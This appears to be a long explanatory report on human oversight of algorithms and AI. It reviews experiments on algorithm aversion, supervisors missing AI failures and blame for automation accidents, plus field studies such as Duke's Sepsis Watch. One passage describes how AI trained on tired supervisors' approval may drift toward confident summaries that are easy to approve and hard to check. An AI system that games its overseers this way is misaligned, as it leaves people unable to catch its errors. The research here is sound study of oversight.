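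These participants had full authority over their answers but could not judge when to override the algorithm. It was much more accurate on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, but people's ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual performance. People who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Their changes also introduced racial bias. They raised the algorithm's estimate in 30% of predictions about black defendants but only 22% of those about white defendants, apparently because they counted prior arrests and convictions again after the algorithm had already accounted for them.

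People can misuse a machine's advice by rejecting it when it is right, as well as by accepting it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point tried to identify aircraft with an algorithm's advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice was 45.1% among the public and 44.4% at West Point, and in both groups this mistake was significantly more common than accepting wrong advice. A hotel that gave its clerk a "restore" button could expect both kinds of mistake.

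### A little control goes a long way

"Algorithm aversion" is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce it. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model whose forecasts they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

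One group had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits on how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of people when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. The differences between the last three groups could be due to chance.

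Being able to move a model's forecasts by up to two percentiles gives people little power. Moving every forecast the full two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, or by about 11%. People who had this option moved the forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles, yet having it raised acceptance of the model by 21 percentage points.

People who could adjust the model earned more, mainly because they had stopped relying on their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that being free to modify the algorithm also made people more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were. This is useful to an employer whose staff ignore a good model, but letting staff make small adjustments would presumably also make them readier to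 accept a bad one, and an adjustment of two percentiles would not protect anyone from its errors.

Woods quotes a 1983 proposal to get physicians to accept a diagnostic program's solutions by letting them enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of those facts. The hotel clerk's request box could similarly keep staff content with an agent that ignores them. The effect may be weaker than in the forecasting experiments, because asking for a change gives less control than making a small one, and a clerk would eventually notice that the requests had no effect.

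Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They also varied whether participants saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other facts. Among people who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

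Authority affected accuracy too. The average error was 128 bicycles for people offered a model they couldn't change, 110 for those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50, and 100 for those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. The model's own average error was about 80, so people with unlimited authority over its predictions did worse, on average, than if they had left them alone.

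### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

Students and online volunteers may make poor supervisors because they do not do the work for a living. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

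The researchers had 528 members of the public do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. In one group, 460 professionals chose without AI grades. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

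The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

The AI influenced individual choices only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of discrimination across the group, which none of the professionals could have seen from their own 12 decisions.

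EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment is a less direct test of this than it sounds, because it paid participants for picking people who performed well but not for being fair, so they had little reason to act on the warning. Real employers often do the same, however. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

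### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Supervision matters most when a system that used to work begins to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, created that situation. As Neely recounts in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block of cases, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the images.

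The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Neely takes this as evidence that a human check is not a control if the human cannot see the error, but the figures are not all bad. At the start, the physicians did about nine percentage points worse than the AI would have done alone. At the end, they got 58% of the cases right with an AI that got none right. Suppose an AI like this worked at 90% most of the time and failed completely the rest of the time. Giving the physician the final say would then improve overall accuracy if the failures covered more than about 13% of cases, since

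81(1 − *q*) + 58*q* > 90(1 − *q*) when *q* > 9/67 ≈ 0.13,

where *q* is the share of cases in which the AI has failed.

In the hotel example, a quarter of the clerk's requests succeeded in time to help. If the physicians could only ask for corrections and succeeded at the same rate, the 58 cases in every hundred that they got right would fall to about 15.

For request-only roles, the physicians' failure to report the decline is more worrying than their accuracy. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. They disagreed with the system in more than half of the final cases, but most did not report a fault. A physician with authority can still help an individual patient without noticing the pattern, whereas a request-only worker can address the problem only by reporting it. Asking directly tripled the number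 of reports, so an organisation that relies on staff to report faults should probably ask them regularly whether the system has changed.

The trial also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to stop people from fixating on the AI's answer. It did not improve performance, and in the final block the physicians who used it scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The trial had only 48 participants, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that the technique does harm. The task tested a single diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

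### When human checking helps

The best earlier benchmark is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

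The heart-sound trial fits both halves of this pattern, since the physicians hindered the AI while it worked and helped once it had failed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics who argue that if an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a human reviewer only adds noise. That argument is fair as long as the AI stays better, but someone has to notice when it no longer is, and the physicians in the trial were bad at noticing.

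Some evidence also suggests that individuals can improve on a good model. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this to mean that people who see a model's predictions can find and fix its shortcomings. Luck could also explain the result. About 165 participants could see the predictions and change them, so at most about two in five of them beat the model. Someone who made small random changes to 20 predictions would beat it nearly half the time. A better test would check whether the same people beat the model again on new cases.

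People are most likely to help when they have information the machine lacks. The participants in the risk-score and bicycle experiments worked from much the same facts as the algorithm, so they had little to add. The hotel clerk, by contrast, can see two guests standing in the lobby. None of these experiments gave people such an advantage, so the results may underestimate what a front-line worker could catch.

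### The ironies of automation

An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show what years of supervision do to a person's skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator with the rest, along with the tiring work of watching the machine. The operator no longer practises the job's skills every day, but has to use them when the machine breaks down, often in unusual and difficult conditions. Operators of an automated plant therefore need more training than before, although automation seems to make training less necessary.

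Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand more of their thinking to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read, skills that supervision requires. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

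They also describe how the damage could spread from the person to the machine. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, further training may push the system towards confident summaries that are easy to approve and hard to check. A request-only worker could add to this problem by giving up. If the hotel's clerks stopped sending requests because nobody answered them, and the vendor took fewer requests to mean fewer errors, the agent would seem to be improving.

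One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the direct evidence on language models is early, including programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Writing an essay with AI is also a different task from supervising an AI that somebody else has put to work. The argument is stronger where it rests on older automation research on people whose job was to monitor machines.

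Proposed remedies include regular practice without the AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Practice is especially difficult in a request-only role, because the worker never makes corrections. A hotel that expected its night clerk to run the desk by hand during a system failure would be relying on someone who might never have restored a booking. It would need to give the clerk a manual procedure and time to rehearse it.

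### Authority is the part that experiments seldom vary

Most of these experiments varied something about the machine, such as its accuracy, fairness or explanations, and gave every participant the same power over the result. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues did vary that power, but they examined whether people would use a model and how accurate their forecasts would be, not whether they would catch a particular error. A drone study that restricted overseers' choices examined blame. Override rates from real workplaces are too ambiguous to show whether power over the result affects how well people catch errors.

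The estimate that a request-only physician would rescue about 15 cases in a hundred therefore assumes, without evidence from a test, that people who can only ask watch as carefully as people who can act. They may watch less carefully once they learn that their requests change nothing. A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups and show every group the same faulty output. One group could correct it, one could send requests that somebody answered, and one could send requests that nobody read. The researchers would count the errors people noticed separately from the errors that got fixed. The first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues included a small part of this design. People who chose the unchangeable model still entered their own forecasts, knowing these would not count, but they did not see the model's forecasts and so could not check them.

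## Experiments on who is blamed when the machine fails

When a front-line worker misses a machine's error, or reports it and nobody acts, somebody usually has to answer for the harm. The hotel clerk is the only person the couple can see, so they will probably complain about the clerk. Whether the clerk deserves the blame is a moral question, but experiments can test whether people will think so. Psychologists have mostly done this by describing an accident to volunteers and asking whom they blame.

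### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, through how engineers divide the work and how reporters describe the accident.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and water drained from the core. A backup supply could not get through because somebody had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had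 no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they judged it from a different tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

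Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned the faulty sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace, only late in the story. Elish attributes this partly to certification rules, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Because this autopilot did so, the pilot was the only component that could have failed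 under those rules.

Elish also describes a case in which lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. Blame may therefore fall on the operator most easily when the press needs an explanation at once and the operator, like the hotel clerk, could see that something was wrong.

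A few chosen accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. The operators and pilots also had real controls and used them badly, so they may have deserved much of the blame. An experiment can separate the machine's effect on blame from the effect of the person's conduct by keeping the conduct the same and changing the machine.

### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact, and the police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show.

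The car had failed too. Its software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Yet within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court.

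The driver was more to blame than the term "crumple zone" suggests. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and her whole job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job to require hours of attention to a car that mostly drove itself, and had removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. A worker who could only send requests to the car would have had a much better defence, at least among people who understood the role.

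### Whom volunteers blame

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) tested Elish's idea on Americans eligible for jury service. Thirty people read 16 short reports of crashes that happened after a car's AI had handed control to the human driver. The reports varied in how long the driver had held the wheel before the crash, how difficult the situation was and how much recent practice the driver had. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged more than 28. The average hardly changed when 100 meant the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4).

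Avery calls this "fumble bias". The term is a little harsh on the participants, since in some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver was quite reasonable. But the participants also blamed drivers who had only moments to react.

In a second scenario, closer to office work, a court's AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old black man when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge followed the recommendation. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half of the 130 participants read this version, and the other half read that a human expert had made the recommendation. On a scale of blame from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. People who accept bad advice may therefore get more of the blame if it came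 from a machine. Participants also rated the AI's capacity for moral judgement far below that of the judge or the expert. Avery suggests that people look for somebody capable of doing wrong, which rules out a machine.

In a follow-up with 80 people, the average was 38.3 among those who read only the story and 49.4 among those who also read about research showing that such handovers make the human likely to fail. A lawyer defending a blamed worker might therefore want an expert witness to explain this research, although the evidence for doing so comes from one small experiment with one story.

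Perhaps people blame the driver because they don't realise how hard it is to take over. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* by also asking participants to rate the driver's ability. Each of the 250 participants, all with driving licences, read one story about a car that had driven itself for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been paying attention, and in others the driver had been using the entertainment system or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

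Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but blamed them more than attentive drivers, whether or not the distraction was deliberate. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points higher than that of the car or its manufacturer. They did not shift blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to prevent the crash.

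Many participants explained that the driver had chosen to use the car and knew it needed supervision. This is a fair argument for blaming someone who reads the news behind the wheel. It is weaker for a driver whose mind wanders, because research shows that long periods of monitoring a machine cause this, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about that research. It is weaker still for employees, who seldom choose the software they work with.

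### A manual mode that nobody has time to use

The drivers in these stories had a steering wheel, but Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, varied whether the person could take control at all. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of their experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had not been using.

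The participants condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode, and they held the manufacturer less liable. The same thing happened in stories about a surgical robot that killed a patient, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray and a program that lost a widow's savings. Yet in both versions of each story, the participants held the manufacturer, or sometimes the hospital, more liable than the human. Avery's participants held the human more liable, probably because in Avery's crash stories the human had already taken the wheel. People seem to blame whoever is nearest mainly when that person was formally in charge at the time.

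A further experiment with 454 Americans examined why a manual mode matters. Participants who read that the car had one were more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and to imagine how he or she could have prevented it. This was true even when they had read that the AI was the safer driver. Arnestad and colleagues point out that people with a manual mode often have neither the time nor the ability to use it. Even so, in another of the experiments, most of the 97 participants preferred a car with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

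This seems to favor workers who can only make requests, since they have no manual mode. Beckers and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people moved responsibility from the driver to the car or its maker when the car had no override. But people without control may still get some of the blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis. Neither group could control the vehicle, but participants held the people in driverless cars more responsible when it injured a pedestrian. Participants thought that someone who uses a driverless car should foresee what it might do, not that these people had more control.

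How the request box looks to guests matters a lot for the hotel clerk. The couple see the clerk type something into a computer and then say there is no room, so they may reasonably assume that the clerk could have typed something else. A request channel could then bring the clerk the extra blame that comes with a manual mode without giving any control. None of these experiments tested this, but it would be easy to test.

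### Blaming the hospital board as well as the nurse

Two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) suggest that telling people about an organisation's mistakes may not help the operator. It should help if people blame the operator because they cannot see who else was at fault. The paper describes an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and gives one patient too low a priority, causing a preventable death. Participants rated how responsible the AI, a nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it were.

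In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions: the system needed the nurse's authorisation for each decision, the nurse could step in when necessary, or the system worked without a human. Participants rated the nurse about the same in the first two versions, although lawyers and regulators care a great deal about whether a human approves each decision or only monitors the system. The rating was very different in the third version, presumably because participants blamed a nurse with no part in the decision much less.

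The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but blamed the nurse just as much. The increase, described as "pronounced" in the abstract, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in blame ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

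On this evidence, people can blame one party more without blaming another less. An inquiry can establish that the board bought a bad system without improving the nurse's reputation. To clear the nurse, it may have to show what the nurse could and could not do. A hospital that wanted to protect its nurses would therefore need to explain their powers to the public, preferably before a death occurred.

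### How responsible the supervisor feels

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put people in the supervisor's place and asked them about their own responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone in trouble, for instance in bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge.

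People with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two actions and people with six, so even a small choice was enough to make people feel responsible. Ratings of the drone's developer did not differ between the groups, so participants with one action did not shift responsibility to the developer.

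Those with one action also made more accurate decisions, but the experiment guaranteed this. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, the AI always left the correct action selectable, so a participant with a single option could go wrong only by refusing it or running out of time. A real system would sometimes leave only a wrong action. Faas and colleagues sensibly conclude that if safety improves only once the supervisor has no meaningful choice left, it is unclear why the law should require a supervisor at all.

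Of the people in these experiments, these participants were in the position most like the hotel clerk's. They had a screen, a task and a button, but the machine had already made the choice. They noticed this, and it changed how responsible they felt. The observers in the driving and hospital stories paid much less attention to what the person could do and more to the person's formal position. A customer may therefore think that a worker in a request-only role was in charge, while the worker thinks they never had a choice. If so, blaming the worker would not make them more careful, because they would regard the blame as undeserved.

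That comparison draws on experiments with different stories, so part of the mismatch could come from the tasks. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, measured both points of view with the same story. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. The human's partner was either an AI or another person, and the story gave no reason to blame either member more. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the human's, or all their own if they were imagining themselves in the team).

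| Who the participant judged | The team's mistake | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| Another employee | Falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Self | Loans that clients could not repay | 59 | 48 |
| Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |
| Self | Discriminatory lending (repeated) | 56 | 45 |

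In every comparison, participants assigned the human more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this largely to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as bound by its instructions, so they assume the human was free to decide.

The last two rows come from a single study. With an AI partner, participants assigned themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they assigned somebody else. The difference was about 10 points with a human partner, so AI did not cause it. People generally judge themselves more gently than they judge others, and this difference adds to the extra responsibility placed on a worker whose partner is an AI.

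In all these stories the employee was free to act. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that if people knew that procedures constrained the employee, the effect might reverse and the employee might get less blame than the software. They did not test this, but it is plausible and agrees with the studies of cars that have no override.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found almost no difference between how people rated their own responsibility and how they rated another person's. Participants made decisions with the help of an automated classification system, then rated themselves and another person in the same situation. Both ratings were lower when the system was more accurate. The average rating for the other person was 5.9 with a less accurate system, and 5.0 or 4.3 with an accurate one, depending on how good the participants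 were at the task. Unlike the people who read about car crashes, these participants had just done the job they were judging. Experience of a role may make people fairer judges of others who hold it, much as information about handovers did in Avery's study. A manager investigating a complaint about the night desk might learn something from working a shift there with the clerk's login.

### What a short story can and cannot measure

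The results also depend on how researchers measure blame. The studies by Avery and by Nyilasy and colleagues made participants divide responsibility between two parties, so blaming the machine less meant blaming the human more. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a finding by the psychologist Minjoo Joo that people sometimes blamed a company less when they had to distribute blame among several parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Beckers and colleagues let participants rate each party separately, and participants still blamed the driver most, so having to divide blame cannot explain that result. It could explain part of the size of Avery's result.

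The stories are also short and hypothetical. Most participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and such opinions may change as people use the technology. Jurors, by contrast, hear evidence for days and then debate it, which can moderate their opinions or make them more extreme. Participants assign blame by moving a slider, which has no real consequences. Outside the laboratory, news outlets blamed a remote assistant in headlines about a robotaxi incident in Austin, and British subpostmasters were prosecuted over losses that appeared only because of faulty accounting software.

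The main limitation of these experiments is that no story included a worker who could only ask for a correction. The human could take over, approve or step in, or else had no role in the decision. Researchers could test this by describing the same harm to three groups and varying only whether the worker could correct the system, ask for a correction or do neither. They could also tell half the participants how often such requests succeed. If that information lowered the blame, employers could protect their staff from blame by publishing the figures, but if it made no difference, the blame would be a response to the worker's position.

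### Is anybody responsible?

Ordinary people's readiness to blame an operator does not settle who deserves blame. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody does. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Such a machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias held that it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons raise the same problem, because if a robot chose to commit a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to punish the robot.

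Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs, and Sebastian Köhler and colleagues are sceptical about responsibility gaps. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Neither requires anyone to predict the particular accident. For example, the owner of a dog that bites is at fault for leaving the gate open even without knowing whom it will bite next.

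Douer and Meyer also describe a responsibility gap, which they call inevitable, but they use the term for the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between a person and an advanced machine. That difficulty does not by itself excuse anyone. A manager may be negligent even if nobody can calculate how much the software contributed to a bad decision.

Request-only roles mostly support the sceptics' view. The hotel cannot predict which booking its agent will wrongly cancel tonight, but it can predict that the agent will sometimes do so and that a clerk without authority will be unable to help. People chose to withhold that authority and to have the clerk's tickets read in the morning, and the results of those decisions were foreseeable. After ten tickets about the no-show rule, a manager can hardly claim to be surprised by another cancellation.

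Negligence law also imposes a duty to find out what is happening, which the four conditions for an effective supervisor did not include. A manager who never opened the tickets is at fault because a reasonable manager would have read them.

Matthias's argument still has some force when a new kind of failure first occurs. Suppose that the vendor tested the agent properly, the hotel had a manager on call, the clerk reported the problem at once and the manager answered within minutes, but another guest had already taken the last room. Nobody was careless, but the couple still have nowhere to sleep. A sceptic can call this an accident, like a burst pipe. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can reply that the agent, unlike a pipe, makes decisions about guests, and that the hotel put it there to do so. Either way, the hotel can owe the couple a room elsewhere without anyone, least of all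 the clerk, deserving blame.

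## Field studies and records of front-line staff at work

Most people in the experiments used the system once, for an hour or less. Nurses, cashiers and police officers may work with the same system for years. They learn where it goes wrong, find ways around its faults and sometimes give up on it. Researchers who watch and interview these workers can find out how they cope and why, though usually in only one or two workplaces. Employers' records cover far more decisions but rarely show what the worker was thinking.

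### Nurses who had to persuade doctors

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) describe how the hospital's nurses made it usable.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a hospital uses an app to detect sepsis in emergency patients. The app shows each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse in another part of the hospital watches the cards. When a red or black one appears, the nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the attending physician,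 the senior doctor in charge of the case. Only the doctor can diagnose sepsis and start treatment. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks over the next few hours that staff complete each step of the treatment.

The nurse can change neither the score nor the treatment, so this is a request-only role, with requests going to a doctor rather than to software. Duke had good reasons to put a nurse between the software and the doctors. The doctors had no time to watch another app, according to Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. The hospital had also tried sending an earlier system's alerts straight to clinicians. For some patients a warning popped up more than 100 times a day, and clinicians cancelled 86% of the notifications.

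The new procedure reversed the usual chain of command by having nurses call doctors with requests. "Are you kidding me?" one nurse remembered thinking. Some doctors asked the nurses who they were and whether the call was related to a lawsuit. The doctors worried that the call would count against them if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. That fear may have led them to take the requests more seriously than they would have based on the nurses' rank alone.

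The nurses worked out a way of making the call, which one of them described to Sandhu and colleagues. The nurse gives their own name, asks how the doctor is, names the patient and the bed, and mentions a test or drug that the doctor has already ordered. The nurse then asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The detail from the chart shows that the nurse has looked into the case, and the question leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Hao reports that nurses also grouped several high-risk patients into one daily call, made when the doctors were least busy, and that head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the new system had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend.

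Saving up patients for the daily call has an obvious risk. The model predicts sepsis within the next four hours, so a patient whose card turned red just after one call could be seriously ill before the next. Sandhu and colleagues describe a call for each flagged patient, so practice probably varied. But if nurses did hold back warnings to avoid annoying doctors, they were giving up the main advantage of an early-warning system because they depended on the doctors' goodwill.

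Nurses often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call a doctor. The app gave no reasons for its scores. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse, as saying that when doctors asked why a patient needed attention, "I wouldn't have a good answer". Another difficulty was that the nurses did not work in the emergency department and the doctors there did not know them, which one nurse said would make it hard to press a doctor to start antibiotics. A study that counted only the requests doctors refused would therefore miss cases in which nurses decided not to ask.

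Hospital managers and clinicians told Hao that Sepsis Watch had sharply reduced deaths from sepsis, but their evidence was anecdotal. Royer (2020), summarizing the report *Repairing Innovation* under the same title, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the benefit came from the nurses' calls keeping sepsis on doctors' minds rather than from the app's alerts. Having nurses call about patients chosen without the model could test this. The doctors were less impressed than the nurses. One complained that whenever he or she ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, he or she got a Sepsis Watch call an hour later reporting a suspicion the doctor already had. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without ever getting a call about them. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only eight nurses and seven doctors, all volunteers, and four of the 15 had helped to design the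 program.

Duke's nurses could not alter a score, but unlike the hotel clerk, they had someone who listened to their complaints about the system. A committee of senior doctors, nurses and managers met every month and changed the procedure after hearing from the first nurses to use it. Two months into the pilot, the developers released a new version of the screen based on what staff had told them.

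### Refusing to carry out the order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

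Hart could not change the treatment himself, but he could refuse to give it, and the protocol required a person to carry it out. Job descriptions leave out this power. The hotel's agent, by contrast, cancels bookings without anyone's help, so the clerk cannot stop it by refusing to act. Refusal is also limited. It stopped the fluids, but raising the patient's blood pressure took a doctor, who happened to be within earshot, whereas Duke had deliberately arranged for a doctor to be on the telephone. The account is Hart's own. His hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

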